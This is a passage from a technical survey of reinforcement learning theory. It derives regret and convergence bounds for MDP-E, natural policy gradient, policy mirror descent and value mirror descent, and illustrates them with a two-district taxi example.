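To prove this, we follow π′ from the starting distribution. At step k, the expected advantage of the chosen action is the expectation of r(s_k,a_k) + γV^π(s_{k+1}) − V^π(s_k). We multiply this by γ^k and sum over all steps. The expected discounted rewards sum to J(π′). The value terms cancel between consecutive steps, leaving only −V^π(s_0), whose expectation is −J(π). The total is therefore J(π′) − J(π), and grouping the steps by state gives the formula.

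Even-Dar and colleagues take their version from Kakade's 2003 doctoral thesis. Neu, György and colleagues remark in the 2014 journal version of *Online Markov Decision Processes under Bandit Feedback* that similar statements had been known for some time.

### Exchanging the sum and the expectation

Let π be any fixed comparator. Applying the lemma at each step t, with π_t as the policy under evaluation, gives

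Σ_t (ρ_t(π) − ρ_t(π_t)) = Σ_t Σ_s d^π(s) Σ_a (π(a|s) − π_t(a|s)) Q_t(s,a).

The weights d^π(s) depend on the comparator and the transition probabilities, but not on t. The sum over time can therefore move inside:

= Σ_s d^π(s) [ Σ_t Σ_a (π(a|s) − π_t(a|s)) Q_t(s,a) ].

The term in brackets is the regret of the experts algorithm in state s, so the experts bound applies to it. A weighted average of these regrets can't exceed the largest of them, so the number of states doesn't appear in the overall bound.

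The lemma also holds with the two policies swapped, but that version does not help here. It weights the states by the long-run distribution of π_t, which changes at every update, so the terms for one state no longer add up to a fixed multiple of its regret. It also requires the comparator's Q-values, which the learner does not have.

The exchange also needs fixed dynamics, since d^π would otherwise vary with t. The 2004 paper shows that if the adversary may also choose the transitions, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee more than 0.875 times the average reward of the best fixed policy, unless P = NP. The argument also assumes that the policy in one state can change without affecting the policy in other states, which fails when states share parameters.

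For small problems, the main advantage of MDP-E is computational. With Q-values in a range of 3τ, its idealised average regret is at most 3τ√(ln A/T), while using one expert per policy gives a bound of √(S ln A/T). When τ = 10, the MDP-E bound is lower only if there are more than 900 states.

### Slowly changing policies

In the real problem, a learner does not immediately earn its latest policy's long-run average reward. Suppose a driver in the original taxi problem alternates each hour between two policies, "work in the centre, and cross to it from the suburb" and "work in the suburb, and cross to it from the centre". Their long-run averages are 1 and 0.5, so the driver would earn an average of 0.75 per hour in the idealised setting. But a driver who starts in the suburb with the first policy crosses every hour and earns nothing.

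The second half of the proof therefore needs policies that change slowly. Let ν_t be the learner's real state distribution at step t and d_t the long-run distribution of π_t. Suppose that successive policies differ by at most ε in every state, again in summed absolute probabilities. Neu and colleagues show that their long-run distributions then differ by at most (τ+1)ε, which gives

‖ν_t − d_t‖ ≤ e^(−1/τ) ‖ν_{t−1} − d_{t−1}‖ + (τ+1)ε.

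One step of π_{t−1} brings the real distribution closer to d_{t−1}, while the change of policy moves the target distribution by at most (τ+1)ε. Applying these bounds at each step shows that the gap between the real and target distributions is at most 2e^(−(t−1)/τ) + (τ+1)²ε. Because rewards are at most 1, this also bounds the difference between the learner's expected reward at step t and the idealised reward.

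Multiplicative weights changes its policies slowly enough. For gains with range M, Hoeffding's lemma and Pinsker's inequality bound the change in one step by ηM/2. If η is tuned to M and the number of steps T, this bound is √(2 ln A/T), so the change per step shrinks towards zero as T grows.

Episodic problems do not need this half of the proof. In *Improved Regret via Variance-Aware Policy Optimization in Adversarial MDPs* (2026), for example, the adversary assigns one reward function to each episode and the learner follows one policy throughout it, so the episode's expected reward is exactly the policy's value.

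### The final bound and its corrections

Even-Dar and colleagues assume that the policy changes by at most √(ln A/t) at step t. Their 2009 theorem bounds the average regret by

4τ²√(ln A/T) + √(3τ ln A/T) + 4τ/T.

The first term is the regret added by changing the policy, and the second is the regret in the idealised setting. The last accounts for the time the learner and the comparator take to move from the starting distribution towards their long-run distributions. The bound does not depend explicitly on the number of states, although τ may.

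The second term is wrong because the paper's Assumption 3.1 misplaces a factor of M. The assumption requires an experts algorithm whose total regret is at most √(TM ln A) when gains lie between 0 and M. Dividing the gains by M, applying the bound for gains in [0,1] and multiplying back gives M√(T ln A) instead. No algorithm can satisfy the printed assumption when M > 2 and A and T are large, because gains of 0 or M chosen by coin toss force a regret of about M√(T ln A/2). The 2004 version has M in the right place. Correcting the later paper changes the second term to 3τ√(ln A/T). Since τ ≥ 1, this is still smaller than the first term, and the theorem's bound remains of order τ²√(ln A/T).

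Neu and colleagues also found that average-reward Q-values can be negative, which violates the assumption that gains lie between 0 and M. This is easy to fix because multiplicative weights depends only on the spread of the gains within a state. Two actions differ by at most 1 in immediate reward and by at most τ+1 in everything that follows, so the spread is at most τ+2, which is no more than 3τ. They also object that the assumed limit on policy changes ignores τ, although the range of the Q-values grows with τ. The objection is correct for a given η, but tuning η in inverse proportion to the range cancels the factor.

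The original proof improves the bound by tuning η for the whole problem. Changing policies adds regret of order ητ³ per step, while the term of the experts bound that grows with η is only of order ητ². The best η is therefore of order 1/(τ^{3/2}√T), smaller than the 1/(τ√T) that is best for the experts problem alone. This reduces the leading term of the average regret from 4τ²√(ln A/T) to 2τ^{3/2}√(2 ln A/T).

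For the taxi driver with τ ≈ 4.5 and two actions, the bounds guarantee an average regret of 0.1 per hour after the following times:

| Version of the bound | Hours needed |
|---|---|
| Even-Dar and colleagues, 2004 | 2,100,000 |
| Even-Dar and colleagues, 2009, as printed | 490,000 |
| The same with M outside the root | 610,000 |
| Neu and colleagues, 2014 | 120,000 |

Even the best of these figures is almost 14 years, for a problem with two states.

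### The discounted template

Computing a good policy for a fixed, known MDP requires only the first half of the argument, because the algorithm evaluates each π_t exactly and does not have to act while the policy changes.

With rewards between 0 and 1, the discounted Q-values lie between 0 and 1/(1−γ). Multiplicative weights with a uniform start and η = (1−γ)√(8 ln A/T) has an average regret of at most (1/(1−γ))√(ln A/(2T)) in every state. The discounted lemma contributes another factor of 1/(1−γ), so for every comparator π*,

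(1/T) Σ_t (J(π*) − J(π_t)) ≤ (1/(1−γ)²) √(ln A/(2T)).

Later bounds on policy updates have this form, plus terms for anything that is unknown or that the algorithm cannot represent. RL Theory's *Politex*, a lecture from an online course, proves the same result with √(2 ln A/T) in place of √(ln A/(2T)). It uses a looser experts bound, which doubles the error guaranteed after T updates and quadruples the number of updates needed to guarantee a given error.

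For γ = 0.99 and four actions, returns can be as high as 100, and guaranteeing an error of at most 1 takes 100⁴ × (ln 4)/2 updates, or about 69 million. Guaranteeing the same relative error, 1% of the largest possible return, takes about 690,000 updates for γ = 0.9 and about 6.9 billion for γ = 0.999. A horizon ten times as long needs a hundred times as many updates. These counts don't depend on the number of states, although each update takes longer when there are more states to evaluate.

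RL Theory's earlier lecture, *From API to Politex*, traces the basic argument back to MDP-E. It credits Abbasi-Yadkori, Bartlett and colleagues (2019) with noticing, in *POLITEX*, that the argument still works when estimates replace the exact Q-values. Politex also runs in undiscounted problems, where the learner has to act while its policy changes. Lazić, Yin and colleagues (2021), in *Improved Regret Bound and Experience Replay in Regularized Policy Iteration*, reduced the regret bound in this setting from order T^{3/4} to order √T under nearly the same assumptions.

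### The best iterate and the mixture policy

The template's guarantee for the average return also holds for the best policy, since the highest return among π_1 to π_T is at least the average, but it does not necessarily hold for the last policy. Finding the best policy requires comparing returns, which is easy here because the algorithm has already evaluated every policy. If the return estimates are noisy, the selection adds further error.

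If π* is optimal, no policy has a negative gap, so when the average gap is ε, at most half of the policies can have a gap above 2ε. A policy drawn uniformly at random is therefore within 2ε of the optimum with probability at least one half.

The mixture policy draws one policy at random and follows it throughout. Its expected return is the average of the policies' returns, so there is no need to compare them to find the best one. Its guarantee also holds from every starting state at once, while the best single policy may depend on the starting state.

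Averaging the action probabilities in each state produces a different policy, which can be much worse. Starting from the suburb with γ = 0.9, the taxi policies that work in the centre and in the suburb have returns of 9 and 5, so their mixture has a return of 7. In each district one policy stays and the other crosses, so averaging their probabilities gives the coin-tossing driver, whose return of 3.625 is lower than that of either original policy.

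A single policy can match the mixture if, in each state, it averages the policies' action probabilities, weighting each policy by how often it visits that state. The centre policy spends 0.1 of its discounted time in the suburb and the suburb policy spends all of it there, so their weights in the suburb are 1/11 and 10/11. The resulting policy stays in the suburb with probability 10/11, always stays in the centre, and has a return of 7. This works because the return is linear in the occupancy measure over state-action pairs.

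### Bandit feedback

MDP-E needs the reward of every state and action, but under bandit feedback the learner observes only the reward of the action it took in the state it occupied. In the conference version of their paper, Neu and colleagues (2010) extended the method to this case. They still assumed known dynamics and fast mixing, and also assumed that every policy spends at least a share β > 0 of its time in each state.

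Their algorithm replaces the missing reward function with an estimate. For the state and action that occurred, the estimate is the observed reward divided by the probability of that pair, and for every other pair it is zero. If the driver had a probability of 0.3 of being in the centre and 0.5 of staying once there, an observed reward of 0.6 gives an estimate of 0.6/0.15 = 4. The estimate for this pair is zero the other 85% of the time, so its average is 0.6, the true reward. The Q-values depend linearly on the rewards, so the Q-values computed from these estimates are also correct on average.

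The algorithm divides by the probability of a state, so this probability must not be zero. Knowing the learner's position one step ago might rule out most states, giving them zero probability. The algorithm therefore calculates the probability from information about τ ln T steps old, because a position that old has little influence on the current state. For the same reason, the policy uses each Q-estimate only after that delay. The denominator also includes the probability of the action, which the algorithm keeps above zero by giving every action a small uniform probability.

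The 2010 proof gives a regret of order T^{2/3}(ln T)^{1/3}, and Neu and colleagues suspected that √T was possible. In 2014 they proved it for a slightly modified algorithm, up to a logarithmic factor. An estimated Q-value can be very large for an action the policy rarely takes, but the product of the estimate and the action's probability stays bounded, and the newer proof uses this product wherever it can. The main term of the regret is of order

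√(τ³ T A ln A ln T / β).

The bound now depends on the number of actions A through A ln A, instead of ln A as with full information. It also depends on the number of states S again, through 1/β. Each state's share is at least β and the shares sum to at most one, so 1/β is at least S. With 100 states, the factor √(1/β) is at least 10.

Without the mixing assumption, the gap in regret between full-information and bandit feedback widens. *Learning in Online MDPs* (Chandrasekaran and Tewari, 2021) studies communicating MDPs, in which, for every pair of states, some policy leads from the first to the second in finite expected time. The original taxi problem is one of these. For full information and deterministic transitions, the paper gives an efficient algorithm with regret of order √T. With bandit feedback, the best possible order is T^{2/3}, even when transitions are deterministic. The lower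 bound comes from problems in which every change of action incurs a loss, just as crossing between districts costs the taxi driver an hour's pay.

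## Natural policy gradient with exact values: faster than 1/√T

The discounted template holds even if an adversary chooses the gains. In an ordinary MDP, the rewards stay the same and the Q-values change only because the policy changes. If the algorithm also evaluates every policy exactly, multiplicative weights needs far fewer updates than the template implies. For tabular softmax policies, the multiplicative weights update is the natural policy gradient (NPG), which Kakade introduced in 2001 as an improvement on ordinary gradient ascent.

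### From the natural gradient to multiplicative weights

A tabular softmax policy has one parameter θ(s,a) for every state and action, and picks action a in state s with probability proportional to exp(θ(s,a)). Write Adv_t(s,a) for the advantage under π_t and d_t for its occupancy measure. The ordinary gradient of the return has the entries

∂J/∂θ(s,a) = d_t(s) π_t(a|s) Adv_t(s,a) / (1−γ).

Ordinary gradient ascent hardly changes the parameters of rare states and rare actions, even when their advantages are large, because the gradient contains the factors d_t(s) and π_t(a|s). It is therefore slow when a good action starts with a tiny probability.

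NPG multiplies the gradient by the pseudoinverse of the Fisher information matrix

F = E[∇ln π_t(a|s) ∇ln π_t(a|s)ᵀ],

where s comes from d_t and a from π_t(·|s). For a small parameter change δ, half of δᵀFδ is approximately the KL divergence between the old and new action probabilities, averaged over the states the policy visits. NPG therefore measures the length of a step by how much the policy changes, instead of by how much the parameters change.

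For the softmax table, the result has a simple form. If w is any vector with one entry per state-action pair, then w·∇ln π_t(a|s) equals w(s,a) minus the average of w in state s under π_t. The advantages average to zero in every state, so choosing w = Adv_t gives Adv_t(s,a) itself. Multiplying F by the vector of advantages then gives

F Adv_t = E[Adv_t(s,a) ∇ln π_t(a|s)] = (1−γ) ∇J(π_t).

The natural gradient is therefore Adv_t/(1−γ), up to a constant in each state that cancels when the softmax normalises. This holds if the policy can reach every state. A parameter step of size β gives

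π_{t+1}(a|s) = π_t(a|s) exp(η Adv_t(s,a)) / Z_t(s), with η = β/(1−γ),

where Z_t(s) = Σ_a π_t(a|s) exp(η Adv_t(s,a)). This is multiplicative weights on the advantages in each state. The occupancy measure has disappeared, so the update is the same for every starting distribution.

Agarwal and colleagues state their results in terms of β, while most later papers use η, so comparing their constants requires accounting for the conversion factor of 1−γ.

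### Every update improves the policy

With exact values and fixed rewards, an NPG update never lowers the value of any state, whereas an update in the experts problem can leave the learner worse off if the gains then reverse.

The exponential function is convex and the advantages average to zero under π_t, so Z_t(s) is at least 1 and ln Z_t(s) is at least 0. Rearranging the update gives η Adv_t(s,a) = ln(π_{t+1}(a|s)/π_t(a|s)) + ln Z_t(s). We now apply the performance difference lemma to two successive policies, weighting states by the occupancy measure of the new one:

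J(π_{t+1}) − J(π_t) = 1/((1−γ)η) × Σ_s d_{t+1}(s) [KL(π_{t+1}(·|s) ‖ π_t(·|s)) + ln Z_t(s)].

Both terms in the brackets are non-negative, so the return can't fall. The first step of an episode alone contributes a share 1−γ of discounted time, which means that d_{t+1}(s) is at least 1−γ times the starting probability of s. If we start in a single state s and drop the KL term, this gives

V_{t+1}(s) − V_t(s) ≥ ln Z_t(s)/η.

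For the coin-tossing taxi driver with η = 1, the inequality guarantees that the first update raises the value by at least 0.009 in the suburb and 0.18 in the centre. The actual increases are 1.96 and 2.41. They are larger because the inequality includes only the immediate effect of changing the action in the current state, while most of the driver's improvement comes from acting better later.

### The 1/T bound

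The experts proof began with an exact formula for the change in one round. With the optimal policy π* as comparator and the advantages as gains, it reads

Σ_a π*(a|s) Adv_t(s,a) = (1/η) [KL(π*(·|s) ‖ π_t(·|s)) − KL(π*(·|s) ‖ π_{t+1}(·|s)) + ln Z_t(s)].

At this point the adversarial proof used Hoeffding's lemma to bound ln Z_t(s), which produced the step term ηTM²/8. The improvement inequality gives a different bound, because ln Z_t(s)/η is at most V_{t+1}(s) − V_t(s). When we sum over T updates, the intermediate values cancel and leave V_{T+1}(s) − V_1(s), which can't exceed 1/(1−γ). From a uniform start, the divergences contribute at most ln A/η, as before. The regret in every state is therefore at most

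ln A/η + 1/(1−γ),

however large T is.

Averaging over the states that π* visits and multiplying by 1/(1−γ) gives the sum of the value gaps. Since returns never fall, the policy after T updates, π_{T+1}, is at least as good as the average of the earlier ones. Hence

J(π*) − J(π_{T+1}) ≤ ln A/((1−γ)ηT) + 1/((1−γ)²T).

Agarwal and colleagues proved this bound, which applies to the last iterate, so no mixture policy is needed. If η is at least (1−γ) ln A, the first term is no larger than the second, and 2/((1−γ)²ε) updates are enough for an error of ε. This number does not depend on the number of states or actions. For projected gradient ascent on the action probabilities, the same paper's bound on the number of updates is of order D²SA/((1−γ)⁶ε²), where D measures how poorly the starting distribution covers the states that an optimal policy visits.

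For γ = 0.99, four actions and an error of at most 1 out of 100, this means 20,000 updates, compared with about 69 million for the adversarial template. Most of the difference comes from the step size. The template has to keep its step term small, so it sets η to about 0.000004, while the new bound allows any η of at least 0.0139. With the template's step size, the new proof would still require about 35 million NPG updates, half as many as the template.

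With η = 0.0139 and 20,000 updates, Hoeffding's lemma gives a step term of about 347,000. The telescoping sum replaces this with 100, the most a state's value can improve in total.

### Fixed and changing rewards

Both proofs bound the same sum of ln Z_t(s). Hoeffding's lemma uses only the range of the gains, whereas the telescoping sum requires the rewards to stay the same between updates. Jonckheere, Mignacco and Stoltz (2023) connect the two cases in *Policy Optimization via Adv2*. They study episodic problems whose rewards may change between episodes, and bound the regret of exponential weights with a constant η by the number of changes.

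The argument carries over to discounted problems. Suppose the rewards change n times during T updates. Within each of the n+1 stretches of fixed rewards, the improvements telescope to at most 1/(1−γ), so the regret in every state is at most

ln A/η + (n+1)/(1−γ).

With n = 0, this is the bound behind the 1/T rate. If the rewards change at every update, this bound grows in proportion to T, and Hoeffding's lemma with a tuned step size gives a better bound, of order √T. For γ = 0.99 and η = 0.0139, Hoeffding's lemma adds about 17 per update, while each change of rewards adds at most 100. The bound that counts changes is therefore smaller if the rewards stay fixed for six or more updates on average.

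When rewards are fixed, the last iterate of exponential weights converges. Jonckheere and colleagues also extend this result to a large class of no-regret algorithms with a property they call monotonicity of weights.

### Geometric convergence with a constant step

Even the 1/T bound can be much larger than the actual gap. For the taxi driver with η = 1, it guarantees a gap of at most 10.7 after ten updates, which is uninformative because no return exceeds 10. The actual gap is already below 0.01, and each further update multiplies it by about 0.67.

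*On the Linear convergence of Natural Policy Gradient Algorithm* (Khodadadian, Jhunjhunwala and colleagues, 2021) explains this behaviour. "Linear convergence" is the optimisation term for geometric decay. Let Δ be the smallest amount by which a non-optimal action falls short of an optimal one, measured by the optimal policy's advantage function. For the taxi driver, staying in the suburb falls short by 0.4 and leaving the centre by 1.9, so Δ = 0.4.

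A non-optimal action's advantage under π_t exceeds its advantage under the optimal policy by at most the current value gap. Once the value gap is below Δ/2, every non-optimal action has an advantage of −Δ/2 or less. Each update then multiplies the probability of each such action by at most e^(−ηΔ/2), and the value gap shrinks as these probabilities do. As the value gap approaches zero, the factor approaches e^(−ηΔ), which is 0.67 for the taxi driver. A lower bound for one-state problems shows that this dependence on Δ is unavoidable with a constant step.

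The proof uses the 1/T bound to find a time by which the fast phase must have begun. For the taxi driver this is 535 updates, although the gap actually falls below Δ/2 after four. The paper gives a smaller threshold because it applies the bound of Agarwal and colleagues, which is stated in terms of β, to an update that uses η, and so mistakenly omits a factor of 1/(1−γ) from the ln A term. Restoring the factor delays the guaranteed start of the fast phase but does not change the geometric rate.

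In practice Δ may be tiny, and nobody knows it in advance. The fast phase is guaranteed only once the error bound falls below Δ, so the 1/T bound is the relevant one for target errors larger than Δ.

### Entropy regularisation

Another way to obtain a geometric rate is to change the objective. Entropy regularisation adds a bonus to every reward equal to τ times the entropy of the policy's action probabilities, −Σ_a π(a|s) ln π(a|s). The entropy lies between 0 and ln A and is largest for the uniform distribution. The mirror-descent step becomes

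π_{t+1}(a|s) ∝ π_t(a|s)^{1/(1+ητ)} exp(ηQ_t(s,a)/(1+ητ)),

where Q_t now includes future bonuses. In plain NPG, the first Q-values count for as much as the latest ones forever. Here every update divides the old log-probabilities by 1+ητ, so the influence of early mistakes fades geometrically.

Cen and colleagues prove geometric convergence for NPG with this bonus, and Zhan and colleagues extend the result to convex regularisers that need not be smooth. Lan's *Policy Mirror Descent for Reinforcement Learning* (2021) proves a geometric rate for strongly convex regularisers without using the contraction argument of classical dynamic programming. Depending on the theorem, each update multiplies the error by γ or by a factor that approaches γ as η grows.

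These rates describe convergence to the optimal policy of the regularised problem. That policy's return in the original problem can be up to τ ln A/(1−γ) below the best. For γ = 0.99 and four actions, τ must be at most 0.0036 to keep this loss below 0.5. At τ = 0.0036, η has to be about 2.8, roughly 200 times the step size in the 1/T bound, for the old log-probabilities to fade as fast as γ^t.

A fixed τ also limits the final accuracy, so higher accuracy requires a new run with a smaller τ. Lan avoids this with a regulariser whose weight shrinks during the run, and obtains a geometric rate for the original problem. Later work showed that growing step sizes also give a geometric rate, without a regulariser.

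### Larger steps and policy iteration

As η tends to infinity, the penalty in the mirror-descent step disappears and the new policy puts all its probability on the actions with the highest current Q-values. This is policy iteration, which multiplies the largest value gap over all states by at most γ in each iteration. With γ = 0.99, a gap of at most 100 falls to 1 within 459 iterations.

Xiao proved in 2022 that policy mirror descent converges geometrically if its step sizes grow geometrically. Lin and Zhang (2022) restate the theorem in *On the Convergence of Policy in Unregularized Policy Mirror Descent*. Each update multiplies the bound by 1 − 1/ϑ, where ϑ is 1/(1−γ) times the largest ratio, over all states, of the share of time spent in a state under the optimal policy to that state's starting probability. If the taxi driver is equally likely to start in either district, and spends 0.95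 of the time in the centre under the optimal policy, then ϑ = 10 × 0.95/0.5 = 19. The factor is then 0.947, which is somewhat slower than γ = 0.9. With 100 equally likely starting states and an optimal policy that keeps the driver in one of them nearly all the time, the factor is about 0.999. If the driver always starts in the suburb, ϑ is infinite and the theorem gives no guarantee.

Johnson, Pike-Burke and Rebeschini (2023), in *Optimal Convergence Rate for Exact Policy Mirror Descent*, remove this dependence on the starting distribution by not using the performance difference lemma. Let G_t be the largest gap V*(s) − V_t(s) over all states. The Q-values of π_t fall short of the optimal ones by at most γG_t, because any shortfall in future values arrives one step later. Since the updates also improve the policy, it follows that in every state

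V*(s) − V_{t+1}(s) ≤ γG_t + Σ_a (g_t(a|s) − π_{t+1}(a|s)) Q_t(s,a),

where g_t is the greedy policy that policy iteration would choose. The last term measures how far the mirror-descent step falls short of the greedy one. By the optimality of the mirror-descent step, it is at most D(g_t, π_t)/η_t, where D is the Bregman divergence in that state. If the algorithm makes η_t large enough to keep this below c_t, then

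G_{t+1} ≤ γG_t + c_t.

Choosing c_t = γ^{2t} gives a gap of at most 2γ^T/(1−γ) after T updates, from every starting state and for every suitable Bregman divergence. The step size must be large when the greedy action still has a low probability, but it can be small when the policy is already nearly greedy. Khodadadian and colleagues had proved a similar result for NPG, but their step size also grows as the difference between the best and second-best Q-values shrinks, so it can become very large when those values are nearly equal.

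The following guarantees are for γ = 0.99, four actions and an error of at most 1 out of 100.

| Guarantee | Step size η | Updates |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial template | 0.000004 | 69 million |
| 1/T bound | 0.0139 | 20,000 |
| Johnson and colleagues, adaptive steps | 1.4 at first, then larger if needed | 528 |
| Policy iteration | infinite | 459 |

If the greedy action in some state still had a probability of only 1/4 at update 500, the adaptive rule with the KL penalty would need a step size of about 32,000.

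No choice of step sizes can do much better in the worst case. For any n, Johnson and colleagues construct MDPs with 2n+1 states in which the gap after T < n updates is still at least γ^T/2 times the initial gap. With γ = 0.99 and 781 states, reducing the gap to 1% of its initial value can take at least 390 updates. This lower bound applies to every algorithm that raises the probability of the currently greedy action at each update, including ordinary policy gradient. The bound can't hold for all T, because policy iteration finds an optimal policy after finitely many iterations. They also prove that the step size in NPG must grow adaptively, in the sense that some MDPs require large steps in n different updates.

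Close to the optimum, convergence can be even faster. Policy iteration is equivalent to Newton's method for solving the equations that define the optimal values. Khodadadian and colleagues show that, under a smoothness condition, NPG with rapidly growing step sizes converges quadratically, as Newton's method does, so the error after each update is of the order of the square of the previous error.

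### What large steps cost when values are noisy

All these rates assume exact Q-values. With estimated values, a large step can turn a small error into a large change of policy. Suppose two actions in a state differ by 0.5 in true Q-value, and the estimated difference has an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation 1 at every update. Policy iteration then has a 31% chance of picking the worse action at each update, and this chance does not fall with more updates.

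Multiplicative weights adds up the estimates, so independent errors partly cancel, but a persistent bias would not. With η = 0.0139, the log-odds in favour of the better action are about 6.9 after 1,000 updates, with a standard deviation of 0.44. The probability of the better action is then close to 0.999.

Without averaging, the theory of large steps requires very accurate estimates. Johnson and colleagues extend their result to a setting where a simulator can generate samples from any state and action. For γ = 0.99 and an error of 1, their theorem requires about 600 updates. Before each update, the algorithm must simulate more than 10¹⁴ trajectories of 1,659 steps from every state-action pair. The total number of samples is of order SA/((1−γ)⁸ε²), up to logarithms, while the known lower bound has (1−γ)³ in place of (1−γ)⁸. Part of the excess comes from the simple estimator they use, and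 they leave open whether policy mirror descent can reach the lower bound.

### Convergence of the policy

The value gap can tend to zero without the policies converging. If two actions in a state are equally good, the policy could keep shifting probability between them without changing the return.

For NPG, the value gaps G_t bound this drift. Let a and b both be optimal in state s. Each update changes the logarithm of π_t(a|s)/π_t(b|s) by η(Q_t(s,a) − Q_t(s,b)). The two Q-values have the same limit, and neither is more than γG_t below it, so the size of the change is at most ηγG_t. If the gaps have a finite sum, the total drift is finite and the ratio converges. Geometric decay of the gaps guarantees a finite sum, but the 1/T bound does not, because the sum of 1/t over T updates grows like ln T.

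Li and Wei (2026), in *On the Policy Convergence of Policy Mirror Descent Methods*, generalise this idea to decomposable penalties, whose defining function has the form φ(p) = Σ_a ψ(p(a)). Under standard conditions on ψ, they prove that policy mirror descent with any constant step size converges to a single optimal policy, even when there are many. The speed depends on the slope of ψ at probabilities 0 and 1:

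| Penalty | ψ(x) | Value error after T updates |
|---|---|---|
| Squared Euclidean | x²/2 | exactly zero from some update on |
| KL | x ln x | roughly e^(−ηΔT) |
| Tsallis, 0 < q < 1 | −x^q/(1−q) | of order T^(−1/(1−q)) |
| Hellinger | −√(1−x²) | of order 1/T² if some state has a unique optimal action, otherwise exactly zero from some update on |
| Fermi–Dirac | x ln x + (1−x) ln(1−x) | roughly between e^(−ηΔT) and e^(−ηΔT/2) |

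Every update shifts the difference in slope between an optimal and a non-optimal action by about ηΔ or more. If the slope of ψ is finite at both 0 and 1, the non-optimal action's probability reaches zero after finitely many updates. With two actions, constant gains of 1 and 0, and η = 0.1, ten Euclidean updates move the probabilities from even to (1, 0), while ten KL updates raise the better action's probability only to 0.73. The slope of x ln x tends to minus infinity at zero, so KL updates never reduce an action's probability to exactly zero. Lin and Zhang had already proved convergence in finitely many steps for sufficiently smooth penalties, including the Euclidean one, but their smoothness condition excludes Tsallis penalties with 1 < q < 2.

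In October 2026, Li and Wei showed in *Does Policy Mirror Descent Converge in Policy with Non-Decomposable Mirror Maps?* that decomposability can't simply be dropped. They used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 to help find a counterexample with one state and three actions, whose rewards are 1, 1 and 0. Their penalty links the balance between the two good actions to the sine of a slowly growing quantity, ln(1 − ln p₃), where p₃ is the probability of the bad action.

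As p₃ shrinks geometrically, this quantity grows like the logarithm of the number of updates. The probability of the first action then swings between about 0.38 and 0.62 forever, and each full swing takes roughly 535 times as many updates as the one before. The return still converges to its maximum at least as fast as 1/T, because both good actions give the same reward. The penalty is highly artificial, but it meets the standard conditions for the 1/T bound.

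### Value mirror descent

Policy mirror descent needs the exact values of each new policy, and computing them means solving a system of equations with one unknown per state. Jia and Lan (2026), in *Value Mirror Descent for Reinforcement Learning*, replace this evaluation with a single step of value iteration. Stated for rewards instead of their costs, the algorithm starts from V_1 = 0 and computes a provisional Q-value for every state and action:

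q_t(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σ_{s′} P(s′|s,a) V_t(s′).

The algorithm takes a mirror-descent step on these gains to get π_{t+1}, then sets V_{t+1}(s) to the average of q_t(s,a) under π_{t+1}. V_t(s) never decreases as t grows, and it never exceeds the true value of the current policy. Because V_t(s) never decreases, the telescoping argument works without exact evaluation.

For γ = 0.99 and four actions, the basic version with a KL penalty is guaranteed to reach an error of 1 in 20,000 updates with η = 0.0139, the same guarantee as NPG, but each update takes less computation. Jia and Lan then divide the run into epochs of 4/(1−γ) updates and increase the step size from one epoch to the next. Each epoch halves the guaranteed error, so seven epochs of 400 updates, 2,800 in total, are enough.

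In the simplest version of this scheme, the bound on the divergence of the optimal policy from the learned one doubles with every epoch. The learned policy may then have a nearly optimal value while giving some optimal actions almost no probability, which would make it a poor starting point for further training. Restarting the mirror-descent steps from the uniform policy in every epoch, while keeping the values learned so far, preserves the geometric rate and limits the divergence to 2 ln A/(1−γ). In the example, this limit is 277, which guarantees only that the sole optimal action in a state has probability at least e^(−277), so the bound alone does not ensure a useful starting point.

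The benefit is clearer when the transition probabilities are unknown. With a simulator and variance-reduced estimates, Jia and Lan's method needs on the order of SA/((1−γ)³ε²) samples, which matches the lower bound up to logarithmic factors. At γ = 0.99, this order is 10¹⁰ times smaller than the one Johnson and colleagues prove for policy mirror descent.

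## Natural policy gradient with estimated values and restricted policies

In a large problem, an algorithm can't compute exact advantages or store a separate parameter for every state and action. Instead, it estimates advantages from sampled data and uses one parameter vector θ for all states. Agarwal and colleagues extend the regret argument to this setting.

### The regret lemma

The lemma covers any update of the form θ_{t+1} = θ_t + ηw_t. The vectors w_t may be chosen in any way, even by an adversary, as long as their Euclidean length is at most W. The first policy must be uniform in every state, and ln π_θ(a|s) must be L-smooth in θ, meaning its gradient changes by at most L times the distance θ moves.

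For a comparator π* with occupancy measure d*, write E* for the average over states drawn from d* and actions drawn from π*. The error of update t is

err_t = E*[Adv_t(s,a) − w_t·∇ln π_t(a|s)],

and the lemma states that

(1/T) Σ_t (J(π*) − J(π_t)) ≤ (1/(1−γ)) × [ln A/(ηT) + ηLW²/2 + (1/T) Σ_t err_t].

The proof again follows the divergence of the comparator from the current policy. An L-smooth function differs from its linear approximation by at most L/2 times the squared length of the step, so

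ln(π_{t+1}(a|s)/π_t(a|s)) ≥ η w_t·∇ln π_t(a|s) − η²LW²/2.

We average both sides under E*. The left-hand side becomes the fall in KL(π*‖π_t), averaged over d*. On the right, the average of w_t·∇ln π_t is E*[Adv_t] − err_t, and the performance difference lemma turns E*[Adv_t] into (1−γ)(J(π*) − J(π_t)). The fall in divergence is therefore at least

η(1−γ)(J(π*) − J(π_t)) − η err_t − η²LW²/2.

When we sum over the updates, the intermediate divergences cancel, and the total decrease is at most ln A. Dividing by η(1−γ)T gives the lemma. With η = √(2 ln A/(LW²T)), the first two terms add up to W√(2L ln A/T)/(1−γ), which is the optimisation error.

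Smoothness replaces Hoeffding's lemma, which was used for the experts problem. Both give the same bound for log-linear policies, where π_θ(a|s) is proportional to exp(θ·φ(s,a)) for a feature vector φ(s,a) of length at most B. The gains w_t·φ(s,a) lie between −BW and BW, so Hoeffding's M²/8 is B²W²/2, and these policies are smooth with L = B². For a full table, the smoothness bound is much looser because W bounds the norm of the whole table of gains, although each state's update uses only its own row. If the centred gains lie between −M/2 and M/2, W can reach (M/2)√(SA), and the guarantee then takes SA times as many updates as the one from Hoeffding's lemma.

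### Fitting the advantages

To keep err_t small, w_t·∇ln π_t(a|s) should be close to the advantage. The natural choice of w_t is the solution of a least-squares regression on the policy's own data:

minimise over w: E[(Adv_t(s,a) − w·∇ln π_t(a|s))²].

This is compatible function approximation, which Sutton and colleagues introduced in 1999. "Compatible" means that the regression's features are the policy's own score vectors, ∇ln π_t. At the minimum the derivative is zero, so Fw = E[Adv_t ∇ln π_t] = (1−γ)∇J(π_t), where F is the Fisher matrix. The solution w is therefore 1−γ times the natural gradient. An algorithm can take an NPG step by running a regression, without forming F, which has an entry for every pair of parameters.

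For a log-linear policy, the score vector is φ(s,a) minus its average over actions, and the update becomes

π_{t+1}(a|s) ∝ π_t(a|s) exp(η w_t·φ(s,a)).

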